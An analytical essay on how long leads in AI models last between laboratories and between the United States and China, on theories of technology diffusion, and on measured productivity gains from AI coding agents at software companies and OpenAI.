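A company with no access to a competitor's weights or answers can still work out how the competitor built its model. Knowing that something is possible helps a great deal. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other laboratories released their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute.

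Rediscovery is slower than theft because the follower has to repeat some experiments and then train a model. If the training run alone takes three months, the leader has three more months to move ahead. The leader can also learn from whatever its followers publish. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out the advance and reproduce it.

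### How long a lead lasts

The usual measure of a lead is how long ago the best closed model was only as good as today's best open one. Epoch AI compares models using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. AISI uses tests of hacking ability. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its own set of tests in several fields.

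| Comparison | Lag in months | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Open against closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese against American models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro against the frontier, April 2026 | about 8 | CAISI |
| Open against closed models, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Open against closed models, hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

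The four-month estimate is probably too low. Epoch AI used a generous test, which counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamplings. When the open model had to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress, since the best score in Epoch AI's data has been rising by 14 points a year.

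Public tests may also overstate how good open models are, because their developers seem to tune them more heavily for those tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, although some of the difference may come from the outside companies that host open models for private testing. Closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models, so comparing released models understates their lead.

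It isn't clear whether the lag is getting shorter. AISI estimates 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates four months, up slightly from an earlier average of three. AISI's newest comparisons also stop at closed models from February 2026, so they miss the large jump in hacking ability that it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that April.

How far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails American models depends on the test. In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that it rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks. But according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it performed significantly below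 the newest frontier models on hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) argues more generally that open models can look strong and still generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is hardly neutral, but the K3 result fits his view.

Leads within the United States are much shorter. GPT-4 had what Stewart calls a record run at the top of the Capabilities Index. First place then changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held first place for 23 days in late 2025 before OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.3 points more, a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

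### The argument that leads shrink

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that developers with little money will eventually come close to the best models even if the leaders keep spending much more. It measures quality by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of human text. Loss falls as effective training compute, C, rises:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Because the exponent is small, each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30 per cent of what remains above it.

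Suppose two developers both start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 calculations. One keeps spending $1,000 per model, and the other increases its spending 3.57-fold every year. Chips get 1.4 times better a year and algorithms 2.8 times, which helps both. Effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year for the poor developer and 14-fold for the rich one. After t years, the difference in their loss is

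0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The table gives values calculated from this formula.

| Years | Rich developer's advantage in compute | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 |

The rich developer's lead peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even as its compute advantage becomes extremely large. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the lead peaks after about ten years. People who only want to run a model catch up sooner, because the cost of running a model of a given quality falls quickly and they can eventually afford to run the best one.

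Some evidence supports this. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on the Capabilities Index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, released the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that it took about a ninth to a twelfth of GPT-5's training compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. The paper found that cheap models were catching up with the best ones in a test of general knowledge. But when it compared models by size instead, the gap appeared constant or growing.

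The weak point is the step from loss to usefulness. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time, while one that gets 98 per cent right completes it 13 per cent of the time. The paper's own calculations show the leader keeping its advantage for longer on tasks with more steps. AISI's results point the same way. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short hacking tasks but nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. (AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has few of them.)

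The paper also concedes that its model may fail in competitive settings, where a small difference in skill can decide who wins, and for AI models that learn from their own trial and error instead of from human text. Leading developers now rely heavily on trial-and-error training. The slow decline of prediction error on human text toward a floor is little evidence of how far such training can go.

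So far the lag looks fairly steady rather than shrinking. This isn't a clean test of the paper's argument, though, because the laboratories behind the leading open models don't have fixed budgets and have been raising their training compute along with everyone else.

### A better model against more chips

A country can lose its lead when a rival obtains its model, even if its own output stays the same. Suppose country A's model gets three times as much work out of each chip as country B's, but A has half as many chips. If A has one unit of chips and B has two, A produces 3 × 1 = 3 and B produces 1 × 2 = 2. If B then obtains A's model, B produces 3 × 2 = 6, while A still produces 3.

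If the lead lasts seven months, A builds up a surplus of seven units, one for each month. B then gains three units on A every month and wipes out the surplus in about ten weeks. A's early work counts for more if B cannot undo it by working harder later, for instance if A repairs its own software before B can attack it. That requires A's organisations to use the model within months, but many take longer than that to adopt new technology.

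B may also end up with a model that is cheaper to run. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. If the whole difference came from hardware, B would finish about 2.5 times as many tasks per chip as A, and A would finish one task for every five that B finished. List prices include profit margins, so the size of A's disadvantage is uncertain. If B releases its model's weights, A can run that model too.

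In practice, B usually follows some distance behind instead of drawing level once and for all. Let g be the factor by which the best model's output per chip grows each year, and L the number of months B is behind. A's advantage per chip is then

g^(L/12)

| Months behind | Output per chip grows 3 times a year | Output per chip grows 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
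| 14 | 3.6 | 14.7 |

If A has half as many chips as B, it needs more than a twofold advantage to stay ahead. A seven-month lead gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. The advantage is just under twofold if progress is threefold a year, and well over twofold if progress is tenfold a year.

The United States probably isn't in A's position, because it appears to lead in both models and chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The national gap is probably smaller, since those two companies are far from the whole Chinese industry. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall gap has stayed roughly constant, and thinks it is unlikely to narrow for two or three years because of export controls and China's difficulties in making advanced chips. Smuggled chips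 and foreign cloud services give China more compute, but Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much, and smuggling is concealed, so any estimate of China's total is very uncertain. If America does have more chips, a Chinese laboratory that copied the best American model would eliminate the American lead in quality, but America could still run more copies.

### Whether a lead builds the next one

A country gains a more lasting advantage if it can use its better model to develop the next one before its rivals catch up. It can do this without selling the model, so rivals have fewer answers to distil.

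Leading companies can run more copies of better models on their own research, and this could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed fixed. Epoch AI thinks such an effect is likely within a few years. Suppose A's models speed up its research enough to make 1.2 months of ordinary progress every month, while B keeps the ordinary pace. After a year, A's seven-month lead becomes 9.4 months. If the longer lead speeds up A's research further, the growth compounds.

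Those who doubt that A's lead would compound can point out that every model A releases and every idea that leaks also speeds up B's research. If B too reaches 1.2 months of progress per month, the lead stays at seven months. The extra copies may add little anyway, since returns to AI researchers working in parallel could diminish steeply. As models improved, leading companies kept overtaking each other on the Capabilities Index, and followers stayed several months behind. If leads had been compounding, the top position should have changed hands less often and followers should have fallen further behind.

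This record is good evidence that AI research assistance had not produced a runaway lead by mid-2026. It's much weaker evidence about the next few years, because Epoch AI judged in April that the gains from it were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. The companies that traded first place also had similar resources and AI models to help them. A laboratory that kept a much better model private could pull ahead without its lead appearing on any public index.

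## Diffusion as a source of national power

A seven-month lead in AI models is worth little to a country whose companies and ministries take decades to put them to use. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an armed force, can therefore matter more than being first. Suppose country A gets a model L months before country B. Organisations in each country adopt it at a steady pace, and the last ones finish T_A months after the model arrives in A and T_B months after it arrives in B. If B is faster, its share of adopters overtakes A's after

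L × T_A / (T_A − T_B)

months. If A leads by seven months but needs 20 years where B needs ten, B overtakes it after 14 months. Ten years after A got the model, 50 per cent of A's organisations use it, compared with 94 per cent of B's. But if B needs 19 years, it takes nearly 12 years to overtake A. (Real adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up, so this is only a rough guide.)

### Ding's theory of great powers

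Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case for diffusion in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which deals with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding lists three features of these technologies: they have great potential to keep improving, they have uses in many industries, and their benefits depend on further inventions in those industries. Electricity, for example, raised productivity through reorganised factories and new appliances such as refrigerators.

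Many earlier scholars argued that a country rises by dominating a leading sector, one of the fast-growing new industries of its period, and keeping rivals out. Ding argues that the most advanced economies could usually all make the breakthroughs, and that the leader was the country that spread them through the most industries.

Ding thinks some countries spread new technology better than others mainly because of education. At first, only a few experts understand a new technology. Schools and universities turn that knowledge into standard courses and train large numbers of ordinary engineers, who adapt the technology to other industries. Close links between universities and companies help the knowledge spread. In the First Industrial Revolution, engineers learned through evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and by the late twentieth century they learned through computer science degrees.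 Ding told Kuo (2025), in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, that leadership depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valleys than on the channels connecting them to places like Iowa City, where he grew up.

### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

Japan in the 1980s is a good test of the leading-sector theory, which predicted that it would become the leading economic power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* recounts that Japan excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics. But the United States had a broader base of software engineers and computer scientists, and its companies adopted computers for more kinds of work. American productivity surged in the 1990s. Computers changed Japan's service industries too little to raise productivity as much, and Japan did not overtake the United States.

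In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang offers a simpler explanation for why Japan's economy didn't match America's. He argues that Japan had about a third of America's population, so it would have needed three times the income per person. Ding replies that Japan had about half of America's population and came close. By his figures, Japan's income per person peaked at around 85 per cent of the American level in the early 1990s, and its total output reached 71 per cent.

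Ding's population figure is the better one, but his other two figures are inconsistent. A country with half the people and 85 per cent of the income per person has an economy about 42 per cent as large, not 71 per cent. The 71 per cent figure is presumably based on market exchange rates from when the yen was very strong. Kang's point about size still holds, though less strongly, since Japan would have needed twice the American income per person to match the size of the American economy.

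Kang also blames three decades of growth at about 1 per cent a year on Japan's complacency and failure to reform. This is compatible with Ding's account, because a country that avoids reform may also be slow to change how its companies work. Japan's case is strong evidence that dominating new industries isn't enough, but weaker evidence that slow diffusion held the country back, since its population might have kept it behind anyway.

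The late nineteenth century is a better case in one respect, because economic leadership did change. German scientists led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes the American rise to machine tools, which manufacturers in almost every American industry used to make interchangeable parts.

### China's diffusion deficit

Ding says that a country has a diffusion deficit when it is much better at inventing technologies than at adopting them. His *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) gives the Soviet Union as the historical example. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, and American policymakers worried that it was producing about twice as many science doctorates as the United States. But a comparison of several countries in nine fields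 of technology ranked it first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them. The CIA concluded in 1969 that average Soviet technology did not match that of the United States or Western Europe in any major branch of industry. Soviet productivity growth then slowed in the 1970s, which surprised observers who had judged the country by its satellite launches.

Ding argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024) and in his shorter essays that China has the same problem. The table shows three of his comparisons.

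| Measure | China | United States | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference | 29 | 159 | 2020–21 |
| Companies using cloud computing | less than half the American rate | over 85% | 2018 |
| AI papers written jointly by universities and companies | less than half the American number | most in the world | 2015–19 |

China also ranked 83rd in an international index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. Some of the causes are political. Internet censorship and rules on storing data in China have made it hard for small companies to use foreign cloud services, and large state-owned companies have hesitated to move their data to outside providers. China's labour ministry has reported a shortage of 5 million AI specialists.

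These figures support Ding's claim about China's past, but they are a poor guide to late 2026 because most of them cover the period before ChatGPT. The university count also weights large and small universities equally, and a single conference paper is weak evidence of how many practical engineers a university trains.

Kang draws a more favourable conclusion from a figure in Ding's book, which attributes 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to higher total factor productivity. A country that was generally bad at absorbing technology could hardly have achieved this. But the estimates Ding prefers show China's productivity growth falling from 2.8 per cent a year in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7 per cent in the decade after it. China may have been good at adopting factory technology but worse at adopting software.

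### Objections to the theory

Daniel Drezner objects that the theory only works in hindsight, because nobody can tell beforehand which technology will be general-purpose. Ding replies that there are early signs, such as how many classes of patent mention a technology. The objection is now much weaker for AI. A study of job advertisements that Ding cites had already found machine learning more likely to be general-purpose than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain.

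A more serious problem is that the theory doesn't tell a government which institutions to build. In the same roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen complain that the book identifies good institutions by their results without specifying in advance what makes them good. Ding concedes that he has not specified which arrangements work, though he hypothesises that decentralised systems may respond faster to the demand for new skills. He also has no full answer to Drezner's complaint that the theory ignores politics. The benefits of diffusion are spread across many industries, so no single group gains enough to lobby hard for it, and most politicians have left office long before the benefits arrive.

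The theory is also about productivity across a whole economy, whereas hacking a rival takes only one capable organisation. A short lead in quality may matter more for capabilities like hacking than Ding's cases suggest.

### What a copied model leaves behind

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal studied the same problem in individual companies. *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, absorb it and use it commercially. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. A company that does its own research also learns to understand other people's, and one that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to notice useful advances there.

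Their earlier paper, *Innovation and Learning* (1989), expresses this as an equation. A firm's addition to its technical knowledge is

z = M + γ × (θ × R + T)

where M is the firm's own research, R is its competitors' research, θ is the share of that research that leaks out, and T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science. Absorptive capacity is γ, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the firm's own research.

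Suppose M is 10, R is 100, T is 0 and γ is 0.2. If 30 per cent of competitors' research leaks, the firm gains 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16. If all of it leaks, as when a developer publishes its weights and methods, the firm gains 30. If the firm also raises γ to 0.6, it gains 70. Each organisation has to raise its own γ, even when a published model raises θ for everyone at once.

For example, an insurance company that wants AI agents to settle claims can download a capable model in an afternoon, but it then has to provide everything in the table.

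| Requirement | What the insurer has to do |
|---|---|
| Data access | Connect the agents to policies and past claims, often held in several old systems |
| Tools | Let the agents order inspections and make payments |
| Permissions | Decide how large a payment an agent may approve alone |
| Trained staff | Teach people to spot the agents' mistakes and take over difficult cases |
| Changed procedures | Reorganise departments that used to pass each claim from desk to desk |
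| Liability | Settle who pays when an agent wrongly refuses a claim |

None of these comes with the weights. Ding cites a 2023 Chinese media report that found many industrial companies barely used large models. The models performed poorly on specialised tasks, adapting them took too much labour and computing, and companies had no good way to compare them.

This adds a third kind of cost to the fixed cost of training, F, and the marginal cost of running a copy, m. If O organisations each spend G on integration and run N copies between them, a country's total cost is

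F + O × G + N × m

If a million organisations each spend $50,000 to integrate an AI model, the total is $50 billion. A rival that steals the model's weights avoids the cost of developing it (F) but still has to pay for integration (O × G).

### Which armed forces adopt an innovation

Michael Horowitz developed a similar theory for armed forces in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to his adoption-capacity theory, whether a state or armed group adopts a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change the innovation requires. The money matters less if the technology also has civilian uses, because commercial buyers then share the cost. The change is easier for organisations that define their task broadly, experiment a lot and are young enough to have few entrenched habits. The table simplifies three of his cases.

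| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Lower |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High for established groups |

Aircraft carriers spread to very few navies. Britain pioneered them, but the Royal Air Force controlled the Royal Navy's aircraft for most of the interwar period, while the American and Japanese navies ran their own air arms and moved ahead. Suicide bombing was cheap enough for almost any armed group, but it spread mainly among newer ones. The Provisional IRA, which had money, explosives and decades of experience, did not adopt it. Horowitz attributes this to the group's established way of operating, though its dependence on public support is another plausible reason.

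In Horowitz's theory, high costs protect rich and established powers, while a need for organisational change gives newcomers a chance to overtake them. Adopting AI models mostly requires organisational change rather than high spending. An army that downloads an open-weight model pays only to run it, and civilian demand has already funded much of the research. In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz argued that AI with commercial origins would spread to militaries faster than AI developed only for military use.

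Suppose a headquarters uses agents to draft its plans. If drafting takes a fifth of the planning cycle and meetings and approvals take the rest, instant drafts make the cycle only 1.25 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. To gain more, the headquarters has to cut the number of officers who approve each plan, which takes authority away from some of them and puts more trust in the model. A new unit with no existing chain of approval doesn't have to take authority away from anyone.

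The theory shares a weakness with Ding's. Outsiders can measure how much money an army has, but they can seldom measure its capacity to change until it has either changed or failed to.

### Decades or years

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish four steps: inventing a method, developing products, individuals deciding to use them, and wider changes in organisations and laws. Faster AI research speeds up the first step, but the others have their own limits.

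Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric factory. Owners gained little when they replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole building around many small motors and retrained the workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations have good reason to be slow where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Ding also expects a slow process, describing a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades in an interview excerpted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026).

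Those who expect faster change reply that AI, unlike a steam engine, could help people redesign the factory. In a December 2025 post, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people blame slow diffusion when the models actually lack the necessary abilities. He thinks an AI that could do a worker's job would be easier to bring in than a person, because it could read a company's messages and documents within minutes and pass its skills on to other copies. Employers also take a risk with every new recruit, but they would know what to expect from another copy of a model that had already proved itself. Wei and Solingen raise the same possibility as a question for Ding's theory, asking whether AI might be exceptional because it replaces workers so quickly that its own replication drives its diffusion.

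Agents could gain experience much faster by sharing what they learn. If 100 agents each handle different claims and pool their notes, they gather a year's worth of one agent's experience in under four days. But some experience can't be gathered in parallel. A company closes its annual accounts only once a year, however many agents it uses. Companies will also refuse to let agents carry lessons to a competitor if those lessons contain confidential data.

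The insurer's requirements help to compare the two views. Agents can already write much of the software that connects them to data and tools, and they can help to draft procedures and train staff. Only managers, regulators and courts can legitimately grant agents permissions and decide who is liable for their mistakes, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives all of them a reason to be careful. Competition may push managers to move faster, since a new insurer could build its procedures around agents from the start and undercut established insurers. It will do less to speed up courts and licensing authorities.

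Part of the disagreement is about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe tools that people have to fit into their work, while Patel describes an AI that can replace a worker, which he did not think existed when he wrote. The electrification of factories is a good precedent for the tools but a weaker one for agents that can do part of the reorganising, though even these agents would leave the slowest legal decisions to people.

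### American and Chinese policies

China has a national plan, the "AI+" initiative, to bring AI into every sector of the economy. According to the East Asian Institute's *China's AI takes off* (2026), the government introduced it in its 2024 work report, and the recommendations for the next five-year plan endorse it. A State Council document from August 2025 set targets of more than 70 per cent penetration for AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. "Penetration" is a loose term, so local officials may be able to report success without much change in how people work.

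In a paper on China's "diffusion-forward" strategy, Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire study how these targets reach companies. According to a summary by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, local governments quickly turn central targets into their own mandates. Liuzhou's city government, for example, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its machines into the local car industry. By early 2026, companies had registered more than 1,177 generative AI services with the regulator, and state-linked organisations accounted for nearly a quarter of them. Registration shows only that a service exists, so some of these may have few users.

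American policy relies more on private companies. The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed trial schemes with relaxed rules and wider use of AI in government and the armed forces. Ding considers the CHIPS and Science Act's training programmes useful investments in engineering skill, provided the government carries them out in full. But he thinks Washington otherwise worries too much about technology leaking to China, and that turning away Chinese students shrinks America's supply of engineers. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that the retired general Jack Shanahan and the legal writer Kevin Frazier also want a change of emphasis, with the United States moving closer to China's focus on practical uses. CSIS cautions that contrasting the two countries' priorities in this way hides harder questions about their capacity to spread AI.

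The most widely quoted results come from surveys of how many people use generative AI. China Innovation Watch compares official Chinese figures with a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| | China, December 2025 | United States, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Group surveyed | Whole population | Working-age adults |
| Share using generative AI | 42.8% | 54.6% |
| Rise over a year | 25 points | about 10 points |

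The comparison can't support China Innovation Watch's conclusion that China is behind, because the Chinese figure includes children and pensioners. If about two thirds of China's people are of working age and all 602 million users were among them, the rate for that group would be about 64 per cent. The true rate is lower, so either country could be ahead. The Wire China points out that China's top models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, and that diffusion is hard to measure when anyone can download and adapt open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

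These figures also provide little evidence of whether the policies worked, because about 266 million of the 353 million people who took up generative AI in China in 2025 did so in the first half of the year, before the State Council set its targets. The figures don't show what people use it for, either. ThePrint's *China's AI Push has scale. But substance?* says the data are less clear about whether AI is changing the economy or people are mostly trying out chatbots.

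Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that embedding AI throughout society could bring huge growth but also speed up social unrest. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) doubt that China will lead, because of its economic governance and a cycle of weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices. If they are right about demand, better training for engineers won't be enough, because a factory that already makes more than it can sell gains little from agents that help it make more.

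## What organisations have gained from AI so far

Counts of AI users measure how widely it has spread, not how much more they produce with it. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. About 18 per cent said they had in November 2025, and 22 per cent in July 2026, but a shop that drafted one letter with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents. In an August 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Of all respondents, 37 per cent reported any effect on earnings, the same share as before. These answers are managers' own estimates, and "any effect" can be very small.

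Software companies offer better evidence because their systems record each step of the work. A programmer saves a set of changes as a commit and submits one or more commits as a pull request, which colleagues check before merging it into the program. The team then publishes a new version, called a release. AI could help programmers produce commits much faster without speeding up releases much.

### A company that set out to double its output

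*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single company. It examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools.

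| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but some of that increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 in total. Two other statistical methods gave average adoption effects of only 14 and 18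 per cent, but He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that builds up over time.

People probably didn't split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target, since the typical pull request got larger and most of the added ones were new features and bug fixes. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The gain was also uneven, at about 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 but 12 per cent, and not statistically significant, in older ones. This may help explain why earlier studies disagree. He and colleagues cite trials in which developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster, and another trial in which experienced developers working on mature open-source projects were 19 per cent slower. A government department or bank with decades-old code should expect results nearer the bottom of this range.

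Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or from less than $2 to about $19 per pull request. This is still cheap compared with an engineer's salary, but it leaves out the other tools and the time people spent checking the code.

### Reviewers could not keep up

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold. It handled the difference mostly by using AI tools for review, and many human reviewers approved changes without comment. Based on this growth and the shares in the table, about nine times as many pull requests had no human review in April 2026 as before the target.

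Using AI to write code has so far done little visible harm. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes within 14 days. These findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they are weak tests because they miss slow-growing problems, such as code that nobody on the staff understands.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that most pull requests written with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little responsibility for the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. The changes may have been simple, so quick approval does not prove carelessness.

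An organisation that wants to keep careful human review can raise its output only as fast as it can add reviewers or make each one faster. In He and colleagues' data, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

### From more code to more customers

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combined their public activity with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. It compared each new user of these tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI now may be using it privately.

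| Activity | Level after adopting all three kinds of AI tool, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The three kinds of AI coding tool are autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. From the gap between these increases, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. At that value, the weak-link formula limits the gain from unlimited free code to about 26 per cent if writing code accounts for half of spending.

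In a comparison of developers across years, anything else that changed could look like an effect of AI. As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to coding tools without AI, and they found no difference between the two groups' trends before adoption. The decline from one row to the next is also more convincing than any single figure, because a general rise in activity would not by itself explain why commits rose so much more than releases.

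Releases are also an imperfect measure of results, because a team can achieve more by putting more improvements into each release without releasing more often. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at customers. The number of new apps grew on the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store and the Chrome Web Store, but changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four marketplaces.

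The share of new apps that failed to find even a modest audience rose, which is hard to reconcile with a large improvement in the apps available. Flat total use doesn't rule out such an improvement, because people have limited time for apps and better ones could have replaced worse ones. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to discover the good ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need to find customers.

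### OpenAI's 124-fold increase

AI companies use agents more heavily than anyone else, so they should reach these limits first. Naam reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. Taken literally, these figures mean that each experiment used about 78 times as many tokens as before.

That ratio understates how useful the agents are. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* describes the 124-fold rise as growth in the typical research employee's output since December. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), that employee made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year, so the increase starts from a small number. Agents also spend tokens on work other than experiments, such as answering technical questions. But the rise in experiments may be partly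 due to OpenAI's supply of compute, which grew over the same period.

OpenAI's own figures mostly measure activity. By mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, though its real costs are presumably lower because it runs its own models. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the median at $2,400 a day in October, nearly three times what developers at the company in He and colleagues' study spent on Claude Code in a month. Agents also became more successful at research tasks between March and October.

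| Estimated time a person would need | Tasks agents completed alone, March | Tasks agents completed alone, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. Researchers may delegate harder tasks as agents improve, so the rise in the table could understate progress.

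Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* from OpenAI's data for January to July that agents could complete tasks of only about 15 minutes with an 80 per cent success rate and no help. On METR's benchmark, Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about three hours at the same success rate. After the November data came out, Naam (2026) estimated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times those measured inside Google.

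The comparison is loose, as Naam admits, because the tasks differ. A benchmark task comes with clear instructions and an automatic check, while a research request may depend on things the researcher never wrote down. Researchers may also step in when an agent would eventually have succeeded alone. Even so, a ratio this large is a good reason not to predict an organisation's gains from benchmark scores.

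### How much faster AI research has become

These activity measures don't show how much faster research is going. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but the experience of other companies suggests the final gain is much smaller. METR (2026) cites two sets of self-reported estimates, which put the gains in researchers' productivity at about fourfold and about twofold, and says that the reports behind both recommend a great deal of caution.

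OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. If 60 per cent of a team with agents would do as much as the full team without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done with agents. This estimate is a guess based on a hypothetical question, but it is far closer to the rise in experiments than to the rise in tokens.

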